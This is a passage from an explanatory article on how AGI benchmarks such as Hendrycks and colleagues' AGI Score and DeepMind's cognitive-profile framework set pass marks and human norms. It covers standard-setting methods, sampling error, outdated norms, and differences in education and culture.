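| Common sense | Over 85% on PIQA and over 80% on a test of everyday moral judgment; no partial credit | 2% | 2% |
| Science | A 5 in two of physics, chemistry and biology | 2% | 2% |
| Social science | A 5 in two of five subjects, such as psychology and human geography | 2% | 2% |
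| History | A 5 in two of European, US, world and art history | 2% | 2% |
| Culture | Current affairs and popular culture, at 1% each, with no figure | 0% | 1% |
| **Total** | | **8%** | **9%** |

In science, social science and history, a 5 in one subject earns half the points for that part, a 5 in a second earns the other half, and a third adds nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues say they set this cap because they want appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every science. Credit for physics is harder to earn than for the other subjects because it requires a 5 on two exams.

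This scheme fits the definition of the domain poorly. If a 5 puts a candidate at the 80th percentile or above, about four in five candidates who have just finished the course score lower. The exams therefore require more than what is familiar to most well-educated people, even if the questions cover material they have met at some time. However, the choice of subjects makes the scheme more lenient, since nobody has to be good at both chemistry and art history.

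GPT-4 met every exam standard but scored zero for culture, where GPT-5 scored one point. The published table doesn't show whether that point came from current affairs, where the system may use a search engine, or from popular culture, where it has to recognize faces and pieces of music. Current affairs seems more likely, given GPT-5's weak results for images and sound.

Hendrycks and colleagues publish the points for all ten domains, but not the accuracies and grades behind them, so readers can't see how far a model was from each pass mark. GPT-5's 2% out of 4% on Raven's matrices could mean that it was above average, but below the 90th percentile, in both the written and the drawn versions. It could also mean that it was near the top in one version and below average in the other, which a developer would respond to very differently.

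GPT-5 earned its total of 57% in "Auto" mode, where the system chooses how long to think. A third of its 30-point gain over GPT-4's 27% came from Visual and Auditory Processing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero because the graded version couldn't handle images or sound. Another 13 points came from mathematics and reasoning. These results are from 2025, and in August 2026 the framework's website still listed only these two models. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues had considered a score of 100% within a year unlikely.

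### How testing bodies set a pass mark

Organizations that license doctors or certify teachers face the same problem. They have a test and a description of a competent person, and they need to choose a pass mark. That choice always involves judgment, and the established methods make the judgment explicit enough for others to check.

The best known way to set a pass mark is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described briefly in a handbook chapter in 1971. A panel of people who know the field first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Suppose a judge gives five questions chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 3.5, so a borderline candidate should get 3.5 out of 5, and this judge's pass mark is 70%.

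A stricter colleague who estimates 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 arrives at 2.8, or 56%. The panel's mark is the average of the two, 63%, and the gap between the judges helps show how firm that mark is. Panels usually discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did and then estimate again. They need the data because people are poor at predicting how difficult a question will be, as No More Marking observed about examiners.

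The contrasting-groups method starts with people instead of questions. Experts sort candidates they know into competent and not competent, without using the test. Both groups then take the test, and the pass mark is set where it best separates them. Suppose two groups of equal size average 80 and 64, each with an SD of 8. Their score curves cross at 72, and with that pass mark, 16% of the competent group fails and 16% of the other group passes. If the testers consider a wrong pass twice as harmful as a wrong failure, the best mark rises to about 75.

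In the bookmark method, the judges get a booklet of questions ordered from easiest to hardest, based on real candidates' results. Each judge places a bookmark at the last question that a borderline candidate would probably get right, where "probably" usually means a two-in-three chance. The ability level that gives a two-in-three chance on that question becomes the pass mark. Requiring only an even chance would lower the pass mark even if the bookmarks stayed in the same place.

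All three methods depend on a shared idea of who should only just pass, and only the Angoff method can be used before anyone has taken the test. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report using any of them, and they mention no panel or borderline candidate. They also report no results from people who took their tests, and their human figures come from other researchers.

The AP grades are a partial exception, because the exam's own standard-setters decided what a 5 is. They set that mark to tell universities which students could skip an introductory course. Being ready to skip introductory chemistry is a reasonable sign of knowing chemistry, but it was never a standard for adults' general knowledge.

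A panel could still do this for the numerical marks. It would first have to choose among the three versions of the well-educated adult, because someone who only just counts as typical would answer far fewer questions correctly than someone who only just counts as highly proficient. For the 36% of the score with no numerical mark, the panel could at least write a description of a borderline performance, as examiners do for essays and music.

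### How many people would score 100%

When a system is said to match a well-educated adult, it is unclear how many such adults would earn the same total. Nobody has measured this, but some arithmetic gives the range.

Suppose the standards are generous enough that 80% of well-educated adults would earn full marks in each of the ten domains. If success in one domain were unrelated to success in another, the share earning 100% overall would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%. If the same 80% succeeded in every domain, the share would be 80%, the maximum possible. Human abilities lie between these extremes. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of domains, as in the earlier example, about 38% would pass all ten. Most well-educated adults would then fall short of the overall standard for a well-educated adult, although 80% would pass in each domain.

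The actual standards are less generous. General Knowledge requires at least six AP grades of 5, two each in science, social science and history. Suppose people took every exam and each had a 20% chance of a 5 in any subject, counting physics as one exam. If results in different subjects were unrelated, 10% would earn at least two 5s in science, 26% in social science and 18% in history, and one person in 200 would meet all three requirements. If the same 20% of people earned all the 5s, 20% would meet all three. The true share for such candidates lies between these figures, and adults who left school long ago would presumably do worse. The share of people who score 100% overall can't exceed the share who pass the hardest domain, so making the other nine domains easy wouldn't raise that limit.

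The visual generation section of the test seems impossible for an unaided person to complete, because it includes making a short, natural-looking video, such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people need tools for complicated images, but they include the tasks as a proxy for the ability to turn an abstract idea into something visual, which they regard as a critical part of general intelligence today. That is a defensible choice for testing machines, but the video alone is worth 1%, so a person without a camera or a computer could not score above 99%.

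A demanding standard can be defended, since a false announcement of AGI might do more harm than a late one, and the limitations paragraph describes the standard only as a highly proficient person. But it makes a score of 57% hard to interpret. GPT-5 earned 57% of what an exceptional person would earn, while readers will naturally compare that score with the 100% they imagine for an ordinary graduate. An ordinary graduate would probably score well below 100%.

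### A claim about population norms

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the strongest published claim that the well-educated adult is a precise reference point. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, rates definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria to find out which could serve as public standards. One criterion is whether a definition specifies whom it compares machines with. He rates Hendrycks and colleagues' definition "high" here because it specifies the well-educated adult "precisely" and benchmarks that adult "against population norms".

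The appendices don't support this. Only the Raven's bands, worth 4%, use population percentiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't name the population. Another 15% compares a system with a typical or average adult but uses no data on such adults. The "human-level" marks, worth 8%, are averages, and those that can be traced come from small groups of students. The AP and GRE exams have published score distributions, but only for the people who chose to take them.

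Psychologists have norms for many of the tests the tasks draw on, such as the Delis-Kaplan fluency test, in which a person connects dots to make as many designs as possible in a minute. But norms apply only to the questions, time limits and instructions used to collect them, so they don't carry over to a new test of the same type. Even if they did, Hendrycks and colleagues would still need to say which point in the distribution earns the marks.

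By his own scoring rules, the rating should probably be "partial". He gives that rating to definitions that name a comparison class but leave its demographic or other boundaries open, as the well-educated adult definition does. He gave "partial" to Morris and colleagues, whose levels at least refer to stated percentiles.

Aguilera Briones also rates Hendrycks and colleagues "high" on testability because he thinks independent parties could reproduce the outcomes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect less agreement than that, since they allow each grader to give a separate estimate. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and invites others to contest every rating.

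The correction barely affects his main argument. He examines the claim that AGI has already arrived because current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. He points out that this claim uses the reference point of Hendrycks and colleagues without their requirement that a system match that adult in every domain. GPT-5 fails that requirement on its zero for Long-Term Memory Storage alone.

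## Collecting human norms and placing an AI system among them

Hendrycks and colleagues set their pass marks without testing any well-educated adults. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a framework that does require testing people. It gives an AI system a cognitive profile that lists its percentile among adults in each of ten abilities, which they call faculties.

They criticize earlier benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance, but they report no human data either. The profiles in their paper compare invented systems with an invented sample. The proposal is therefore a plan for collecting norms, which publishers of intelligence tests have done for decades.

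### Choosing the people and the tasks

Burnell and colleagues would test only adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks draw on schooling. Within that group they want a demographically representative sample, since they are interested in the full range of human ability. They don't specify the sample's size or which countries it should represent.

Each task should isolate one ability, so that a poor result points to a specific weakness. The questions should be private so that developers can't train a system on the answers, and an independent organization should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in how hard people find them and in format, since an odd format can help or hinder both people and machines.

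The range of task difficulty strongly affects the percentiles. Suppose 1,000 people take an easy counting task and 950 of them make no mistakes. A system that also makes no mistakes is at the 5th percentile if the scorer counts only the people it beats, and at about the 52nd if the scorer also counts half of the people who tie with it, which is a common convention. An easy task can't separate an average performance from an excellent one, but it can show that a system lacks an ability nearly everyone has, which is why Burnell and colleagues want some tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

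### How a publisher norms an IQ test

The newest edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the WAIS-5 of 2024, shows how much work a representative sample takes. According to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5*, the publisher tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 between February 2023 and January 2024. It used stratified sampling, which means recruiting from separate groups within the population so that the sample has the same make-up, in this case matching census figures for 2022 on age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. This prevents the sample from containing too many graduates or too few southerners by accident, but it can't guarantee that the people who agree to take a long test resemble those who refuse.

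The norms for Wechsler's first test came from one small geographical area. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* describes the national stratified sample for its successor, the original WAIS, as a novel idea at the time. Publishers now collect national samples country by country. For the children's version, *Cross-National Generalizability of WISC-V and CHC Broad Ability Constructs* lists separate samples of 1,049 children in France, 1,008 in Spain and 2,200 in the United States, each matched to that country's census.

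An IQ score compares a person with others of about the same age. The WAIS-5 sample has 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band from 70 to 90. An AI system has no age, so a researcher who used these norms would have to pick a band. The choice could change the result a lot on timed tasks, where older people are slower on average. Researchers using DeepMind's single sample of adults wouldn't have to pick a band, but a system's percentile would depend on how many older people the sample includes.

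Borrowed norms are also a weak basis for a chatbot's IQ because they come from a different test procedure. A psychologist gives the WAIS to one person at a time, speaking some of the questions aloud and timing some of the answers. A researcher who types the questions into a chatbot has changed the test, and nobody knows how the 2,020 people would have done on the new version. Giving people the same tasks as the system, as Burnell and colleagues propose, solves that problem but requires testing a great many people.

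### The same conditions for people and machines

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions, response format, tools and any worked examples. Tools are the hardest of these to get right. A system that can search the internet will do well on a test of historical knowledge without remembering anything. Taking the search engine away may not be practical, because developers increasingly sell models as part of larger systems and don't always disclose how the parts work. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, though they concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They think human participants should at least get the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but a history test taken with a search engine measures how well people and AI systems search.

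Some differences can't be removed. People read text with their eyes, while a language model receives it as a sequence of tokens (short chunks of characters). Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

Retesting also works differently for AI systems and people. An AI system can give different answers to the same question on different tries, so a careful scorer runs it many times, but a person who takes a test twice remembers some of it. The number of tries has a noticeable effect even on easy questions. In November 2026 DeepMind released a test of 544 elementary prompts, which Kelly (2026) announced in *Humanity’s First Exam*. The prompts come in families of four similar questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the best five of 18 models answered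 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.6% on a stricter measure, which requires a model to get all four questions in a family right across repeated attempts. If each person in the human sample gets one try, the fair comparison is with a system's average on one try.

People and machines can both perform below their ability. A human volunteer may do so out of boredom. For models, *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of the competition's prize-winners, points out that a benchmark score depends partly on how well the prompt draws out the model's ability.

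ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks for AI, carefully collected human results for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small game-like environments that come without instructions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130, plus an incentive of $5 for each environment they solved. They had one attempt at each environment and received the same opening prompt and list of possible actions as the AI systems, but the staff never mentioned AI.

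### What anyone has collected so far

DeepMind announced the framework together with a competition on Kaggle, a Google platform for data-science contests. The competition offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions, which include planning and switching between approaches. Entrants had until 16 April 2026 to submit their tests and could try them on a set of leading AI models.

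The published accounts of the entries contain many results for models and hardly any for people. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) describes GAUGE, one of four grand-prize winners, which checks whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. The company's researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual questions, and its announcement mentions no human participants. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry that asks models to draw up staff rotas and gives them a criterion-referenced score from 0 to 100, based on the best possible rota as calculated by a program. The top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 84.2. Without human results, nobody can tell whether most adults would do better or worse, especially on the largest rotas, which have 3,360 slots to fill.

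Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions, included five human testers. In one of its games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time, and then kept building. All five human testers found the more difficult set of games, simplified creature battles, quite trivial. This helps show a weakness in models, but it supports only a loose conclusion about people. Even if all five had won every game, the true success rate among adults could still be only 55%, since that rate would produce the same result one time in twenty.

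Similarly, Humanity's First Exam meets the requirement for private questions, since DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts secret, but Rojas gives scores only for the five best models, not for people. The prompts are so simple that most adults would presumably get nearly all of them right, though that too would need checking under the stricter scoring rule.

ARC Prize tested 458 people, the largest of these human samples for an AI benchmark, and believes its study is the largest of its kind. The participants varied in age, income and education, but ARC Prize didn't control the mix, and all of them could attend a session in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each environment. ARC Prize concludes that people can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two participants beat each one. It removed or revised any environment that proved too difficult, so the 100% is partly a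 result of how it chose the environments.

The figure for individual people is much lower. ARC Prize published results for 25 of the environments, which add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Everyone who tried the easiest environment solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest.

The previous version, ARC-AGI-2, used a similar rule. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the human figure listed for it means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved at least part of it. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 tasks in the set used to rank AI systems, and puts the human baseline at around 50%. Small panels also let through tasks that are too hard. If only one person in nine can solve a task, the chance that at least two of nine panel members solve it is

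1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ = 0.26,

so about a quarter of such tasks would qualify as solvable by humans.

| Test | People | Selection | What the human results provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIS-5 | 2,020, with 100 to 180 per age band | Matched to the US census | A distribution of scores for each age band |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 458, with about ten per environment | General public in San Francisco, no demographic control | Number of solutions; number of moves per level |
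| ARC-AGI-2 | Nine or ten per task | Small panel | Whether at least two people solved a task |
| Turn Bench | Five | Informal test group | The testers' view that the games were trivial |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | None reported | Representative adults with upper secondary education (planned) | None yet |

Company reports on new models often give readers less information than this table does. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Citing K. Wei and colleagues (2025), they note that reports may describe a model as "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. In a biology test, the average could be that of doctoral virologists or of people recruited through an online advertisement. Other reports omit the human comparison, even where it would be highly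 relevant.

Their standard would require a report to describe the people in a human baseline, explain how the testers recruited them and got them to perform at their best, give statistics on their performance, and explain how their test differed from the AI's. A report without a baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. These requirements would suit DeepMind's profiles too, but they concern only what a developer discloses, and a developer can fully document a bad sample. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

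### From answers to a profile

Once the people and the system have taken the tasks, the scorer needs one score per faculty for each test-taker. Burnell and colleagues do not prescribe a method. The simplest is to add up the task results within a faculty, but they think a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together might give more robust results.

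Whichever method they choose, scorers have to combine the task scores before converting to percentiles. Suppose a faculty has four tasks, and a system scores 1 SD above the human mean on each, which is the 84th percentile. Averaging the four percentiles gives 84, but fewer people do that well across all four tasks than on any one of them. If each pair of tasks correlates at 0.5, people's averages across the four have an SD of only √((1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4) = 0.79. The system's average of 1 is then 1.26 SDs above the mean, at the 90th percentile of people's combined scores.

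Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median in at least one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median in all ten can match at least half of the sample and would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

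The middle profile is easy to misread, because a system at the median in all ten faculties outperforms a different half of the sample in each. If every pair of faculties again has a correlation of 0.5, the system outperforms only 9% of people in all ten. This follows from the same reasoning that put one graduate in eleven above the median in every faculty. The 99th-percentile profile is less misleading. On the same assumptions, a system with that profile would outperform about 93% of people in all ten faculties, and the other 7% would beat it in at least one.

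### How exact a percentile is

A different sample of adults would have given a slightly different distribution. Burnell and colleagues ask scorers to state the uncertainty of each estimate, and they name poor tasks, tasks that measure the wrong ability, and randomness in the system's answers as its main sources. Their list doesn't include the error that comes from testing only some adults. For a random sample it is easy to calculate. If a share p of the population scores below the system and the sample has n people, the standard error, roughly the typical size of the mistake, is

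standard error in percentile points = 100 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

| People in the sample | Standard error at the median | People expected above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 0.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10 |
| 2,020 | 1.1 points | 20 |

An estimate is usually within two standard errors of the truth. With a sample of 200 people, a system whose true position is the median could easily appear anywhere from the 43rd to the 57th percentile. With ten people, the number who tried each ARC-AGI-3 environment, it could appear almost anywhere between the 20th and the 80th.

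Requiring a system to beat the median in all ten faculties makes this error worse, because one unlucky estimate is enough for the system to fail. Suppose a system is really at the 55th percentile in every faculty. With a sample of 200 people, it has an 8% chance of appearing below the median in any given faculty. If the errors in the ten faculties were unrelated, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 55%. Because the same people take all the tests, the errors are partly shared and the true chance is between 8% and 55%. With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one mistake is less than 1%.

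Placing a system near the top of the distribution requires a much larger sample. If a system outperforms 990 people out of 1,000, its estimated percentile depends on the ten who beat it, and another sample could well have contained five such people or sixteen. Its true percentile could be anywhere from about 98.2 to 99.5, so between one in 200 and one in 55 adults could do better. A sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the population.

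Burnell and colleagues note that requiring a system to match the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but they decided against it because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The highest score depends on one person, and the rest of the data doesn't show how much better the next recruit might have done. They also warn that even a very representative sample probably won't capture the full extent of human ability, so a profile at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny.

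ARC Prize found that a standard set by a near-top player can be unstable. It scores AI systems by how many moves they need compared with people, and it originally used the second-best player on each level. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could lock a player out of the shortest route, so one lucky run set a standard that good reasoning couldn't reliably meet. The foundation now uses the median player. It also raised the maximum score for a single level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level lowers a strong player's overall score less. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The new standard still overstates human ability a little, since presumably only people who finish a level have a number of moves to count.

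A larger sample doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong people. Suppose volunteers for an online study are on average 0.3 SD more able than adults in general. A system at the true median will appear at the 38th percentile, whether there are 200 volunteers or 200,000. With 200,000, the standard error would be only a tenth of a percentile point, so the 12-point error would look like a precise result. This is why the WAIS-5's sample of 2,020 people, matched to the census, is a better basis for norms than a much larger group who answered an advertisement.

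### What a high percentile implies

Psychologists usually care about what a test result indicates beyond the test. The WAIS-5 needs only seven subtests to produce a Full-Scale IQ because people's mental abilities are correlated. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, people 2 SDs above the mean in one will average 1 SD above it in the other, which is about the 84th percentile. So a psychologist can make a reasonable guess about an ability she didn't test.

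The correlation between abilities comes from studies of people, and a scorer can't assume that it holds in a language model. One can safely assume that an adult who is good at calculus will remember today's meeting next week, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Models tested on Humanity's First Exam were similarly uneven. Rojas reports that mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of their wrong answers, although such models can solve difficult problems in mathematics and science.

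The inference can fail even within a single ability. In a digit-span test, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it. Her score is a useful sign of how much she can hold in mind while doing something else, because both depend on the same limited memory. A language model has the digits in its input and can copy out a string far longer than any adult could repeat. It would score at the top of the human distribution, but that wouldn't show that it can keep track of who knows what in a long negotiation. On the wider set of working-memory tasks in the AGI Score, GPT-5 earned only 4 of 10 possible percentage points.

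Burnell and colleagues partly address this by testing all ten faculties, so a scorer doesn't have to infer memory from mathematics. They also want several tasks in different formats for each faculty. But they still have to generalize from the chosen tasks to the faculty, and from the faculty to real work. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how weakness in a given faculty affects an AI system's performance in use, and they recommend testing systems directly on the work they will do. *Designing Games for LLMs* makes the same point about Turn Bench. Decades of research link people's test results to success at work, but little such research exists for language models.

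A system at the 99th percentile on a set of reasoning tasks did better on them than 99% of the human sample, however it produced its answers. This score doesn't show that the system resembles a person at the 99th percentile in other respects, as a reader used to human testing might assume.

### Norms go out of date

Norms describe the people a publisher tested at a particular time. During the 20th century, scores on intelligence tests rose from one generation to the next in many countries, a pattern known as the Flynn effect. The usual estimate for the United States is about three IQ points per decade. Someone who takes a test with old norms is compared with an earlier population that scored lower, so the result is too high.

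To find out whether the population's scores are still rising, researchers give the same people an old test and a new one. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5* reports a study in which 186 people took both the WAIS-IV of 2008 and the WAIS-5, about four weeks apart on average. The order varied so that practice on one test didn't always favour the other. If the population had kept improving at three points per decade, people would have scored four or five points higher on the older test.

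A study of this size can detect a much smaller change. The two sets of IQs correlated at 0.92. If both have an SD of 15, the difference between one person's two results has an SD of 15 × √(2 × 0.08) = 6 points. Across 186 people, the average difference has a standard error of 6 ÷ √186, or 0.44 points. The study's title suggests that the old rate of increase may no longer apply.

The faster a population's scores change, the sooner an AI system's percentile becomes misleading. If norms are 15 years old and the population has gained three points per decade, a system at today's median will score 104.5 and appear at the 62nd percentile. At one point per decade, it will score 101.5 and appear at the 54th. A 1.5-point error is about as large as the standard error of a 200-person study, so it would be hard to detect in a sample of that size. Scores might also fall, for instance if people lose skills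 by leaving them to AI, and old norms would then understate a system's percentile.

A scorer can keep using the same norms or collect new ones. Fixed norms are better for tracking progress, because a rise from the 40th to the 70th percentile of adults tested in 2026 can come only from a change in the system. The scorer still has to state the year of the norms, since the same performance may fall at a different percentile of adults in 2040. A claim that a system outperforms most living adults needs a recent sample.

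AI test questions will probably become unusable before human abilities change enough to make the norms outdated. Once private questions leak into training data, scorers have to replace them, and the original norms apply only to the old questions. A scorer could equate the two sets, as testing bodies do with new versions of an exam, by giving both to a few hundred people. That would keep the original sample as the standard without recruiting thousands of adults every time a question leaked.

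## Allowing for differences in education, language and culture

Norms vary between places as well as over time, because adults differ in how long they went to school, what they studied and which languages they read. These differences affect a norm-referenced score through the choice of sample, which a scorer can describe. They also affect a pass mark through the content of the test, where readers are less likely to notice them.

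### English and American content in the AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and "not culturally agnostic", and they suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures. These parts of the AGI Score have the clearest links to English or to American education:

| Part | Weight | Link |
|---|---|---|
| English usage | 3% | English capitalization, punctuation, usage and spelling |
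| Letters and words | 1% | English spelling and syllables |
| Writing | 3% | Essays from the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools |
| Science, social science and history | 6% | AP exams, which follow American school courses |
| Culture | 2% | Examples that Hendrycks and colleagues call "US-centric" |
| Speech recognition | 4% | Recordings of English audiobooks |
| **Total** | **19%** | |

Only the first row requires English by definition. For the other rows, a grader could accept other evidence, since a 5 on an AP exam, for example, is only one way to earn the points. But the named tests are the easiest to use, and graders who replaced them would have to set their own standards.

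The AP courses cover much more than the United States, with sample questions on Iran's Guardian Council, the Ottoman Empire and the Benin Bronzes. But a system needs only two of the four history exams for full marks in history, so it could earn them with European and American history, or with world and art history and little knowledge of the United States. Either combination counts as the historical knowledge of a well-educated adult.

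The culture questions depend more obviously on a particular country. Three of the four examples for current affairs concern the American president, the American economy and Microsoft's market value. For popular culture, the tester plays the start of "White Christmas" and asks for the next word. Another question is whether a piece of music is one that "most people in the country have heard", with no country named. A well-educated adult in Jakarta could fail these questions but easily pass an Indonesian version.

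Adapting the tests to other languages would take more than translation. Arabic, Hindi and Chinese have no capital letters, so part of the English usage test has no equivalent in them. Spanish spelling follows pronunciation much more closely than English spelling, so finding spelling mistakes is a different task. Test-makers would have to write new questions for each language, and the old pass marks would no longer represent the same level of difficulty.

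The human comparison groups also differ in background. The AGI Score compares a system's understanding of other minds with that of graduate students who took the test in Chinese, and its chemistry with that of mostly American school pupils.

### How many adults have the required schooling

Burnell and colleagues avoid relying on American syllabuses by asking for a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The share of adults this excludes varies by country.

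The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, publishes education figures every year for adults aged 25 to 64. Diario Extra's *Mitad de los adultos en Costa Rica no tiene secundaria completa* reports from the 2026 edition that 18% of adults in OECD countries lack an upper secondary education on average, compared with 50% in Costa Rica. Tertiary education, meaning university and other advanced study after school, also varies. Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania has one of OECD’s lowest shares of higher education graduates*, reports that 19% of Romanian adults have a tertiary qualification, compared with an OECD average of 43%.

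Suppose a system scores 1 SD above the average adult in a country and so, on a normal curve, outperforms 84.1% of all adults there. If everyone without the required schooling scored below everyone with it, leaving them out would lower the system's percentile as follows:

| Population | No upper secondary education | Tertiary education | Percentile among adults with upper secondary education | Percentile among adults with tertiary education |
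|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | 47% | 83 | 66 |
| OECD average | 18% | 43% | 81 | 63 |
| Costa Rica | 50% | 28% | 68 | 43 |

The American figures are 2022 census figures for adults aged 25 and over. The assumption is extreme, so the last two columns show the largest possible fall. If schooling had no relation to performance, the system would stay at the 84th percentile.

Skill levels overlap a great deal between people with more and less schooling. According to Education Week's *Post-High-School Outcomes Vary Around the World. How Do U.S. Graduates Stack Up?* (2026), the OECD found that 18% of workers with postsecondary degrees lack solid skills in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. The OECD also found that 61% of adults without an upper secondary education scored at or below Level 1 in its literacy test, so 39% scored higher. A sample chosen by certificate therefore leaves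 out some capable people and includes some who would struggle. Hendrycks and colleagues' alternative, a highly proficient person with or without a degree, would require a scorer to test people before choosing the sample.

The choice matters even more for a sample meant to represent the world. *Population aged 25 to 64, by highest attained level of education*, a German research ministry (BMFTR) table, shows that 44% of Indian adults had at most a primary education in 2023, compared with an OECD average of 7%. UNESCO figures reposted by Human Progress put the world's upper secondary completion rate at 64.5%, including people who finish very late. That rate has grown by 0.8 percentage points a year since 2000, so it was lower when today's older adults were at school. Requiring upper secondary education would therefore exclude well over a third of the world's adults. OECD's *To what level have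 adults studied?* reports that more than one in three people aged 25 to 34 have not reached that level in populous countries such as India, Indonesia and Mexico.

A percentile from Burnell and colleagues' sample would rank a system among people with that sample's level of schooling, so a claim about adults in general needs a different sample.

Many researchers test whoever is easiest to recruit instead of choosing a population. In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected that their field drew conclusions about human beings from people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which they called WEIRD. They cited a survey of leading journals in which 96% of the people studied came from countries with 12% of the world's population. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human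 Scales*, think the problem is worse in AI research, where the human baseline is often graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They would rather estimate how the world's population would score.

### What a year of schooling adds

People who stay in school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but that could be because people who score high stay longer. Researchers therefore look for cases where something other than ability determined how much schooling people got.

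Between 1955 and 1972, Norway's government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, in different areas at different times. Because the timing was close to random, researchers could compare young men from areas that had made the change with those from areas that hadn't yet, using the tests that every conscript took at 19. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports an average gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year of schooling among more than 100,000 men.

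Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined many such studies in 2018. Their meta-analysis, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*, covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets and more than 600,000 people, and it found gains of about 1 to 5 IQ points per year of education. The wide range reflects three kinds of study:

| Comparison | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Children just old enough to start school against children who had to wait a year | 5.23 points |
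| People with an extra year of basic education, as in Norway, against people without it | 2.06 points |
| People with an extra year of higher education against people with the same earlier test score | 1.20 points |

Later estimates are consistent with these. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a natural experiment, and estimated a gain of 0.16 SD, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. Single studies vary more, from 1 to 10.8 points according to *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

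The estimate for higher education is the weakest, although it matters most for a well-educated adult. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the effect shrinks once researchers allow for the unreliability of tests. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose people who go to university have an average true IQ of 110 and those who don't go average 95. In each group, 80% of the variation in scores at age 18 reflects real differences and the rest is chance. Two people score 100 at 18, but only one goes to university. She probably scored a little below her true IQ, since her group averages 110, and the best estimate of it is 110 − 0.8 × 10 = 102. He probably scored a little above his, and the best estimate is 95 + 0.8 × 5 = 99. So she was probably about 3 points ahead before university had any effect.

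When they both take a new test at 22, the one who went to university will score 3 points higher on average, even if university taught her nothing that the test measures. Over four years, that is 0.75 points a year, more than half of the published 1.20.

If the published figure is right, four years of university add 4.8 points, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. If it is too high, graduates score above other adults mainly because universities admit people who already scored well. The percentile a developer reports for an AI against graduates is the same either way, but the dispute affects whether "well-educated" in the definition could refer to what universities teach or to whom they admit.

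Schooling probably affects some abilities more than others. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes the main purpose of schooling as training specific knowledge and skills, with possible further effects on memory and reasoning. Limiting the comparison group to adults with upper secondary education would therefore probably lower a system's percentile more in abilities that depend on learning than in attention or reaction to simple signals.

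### Testing whether a test works the same way in two groups

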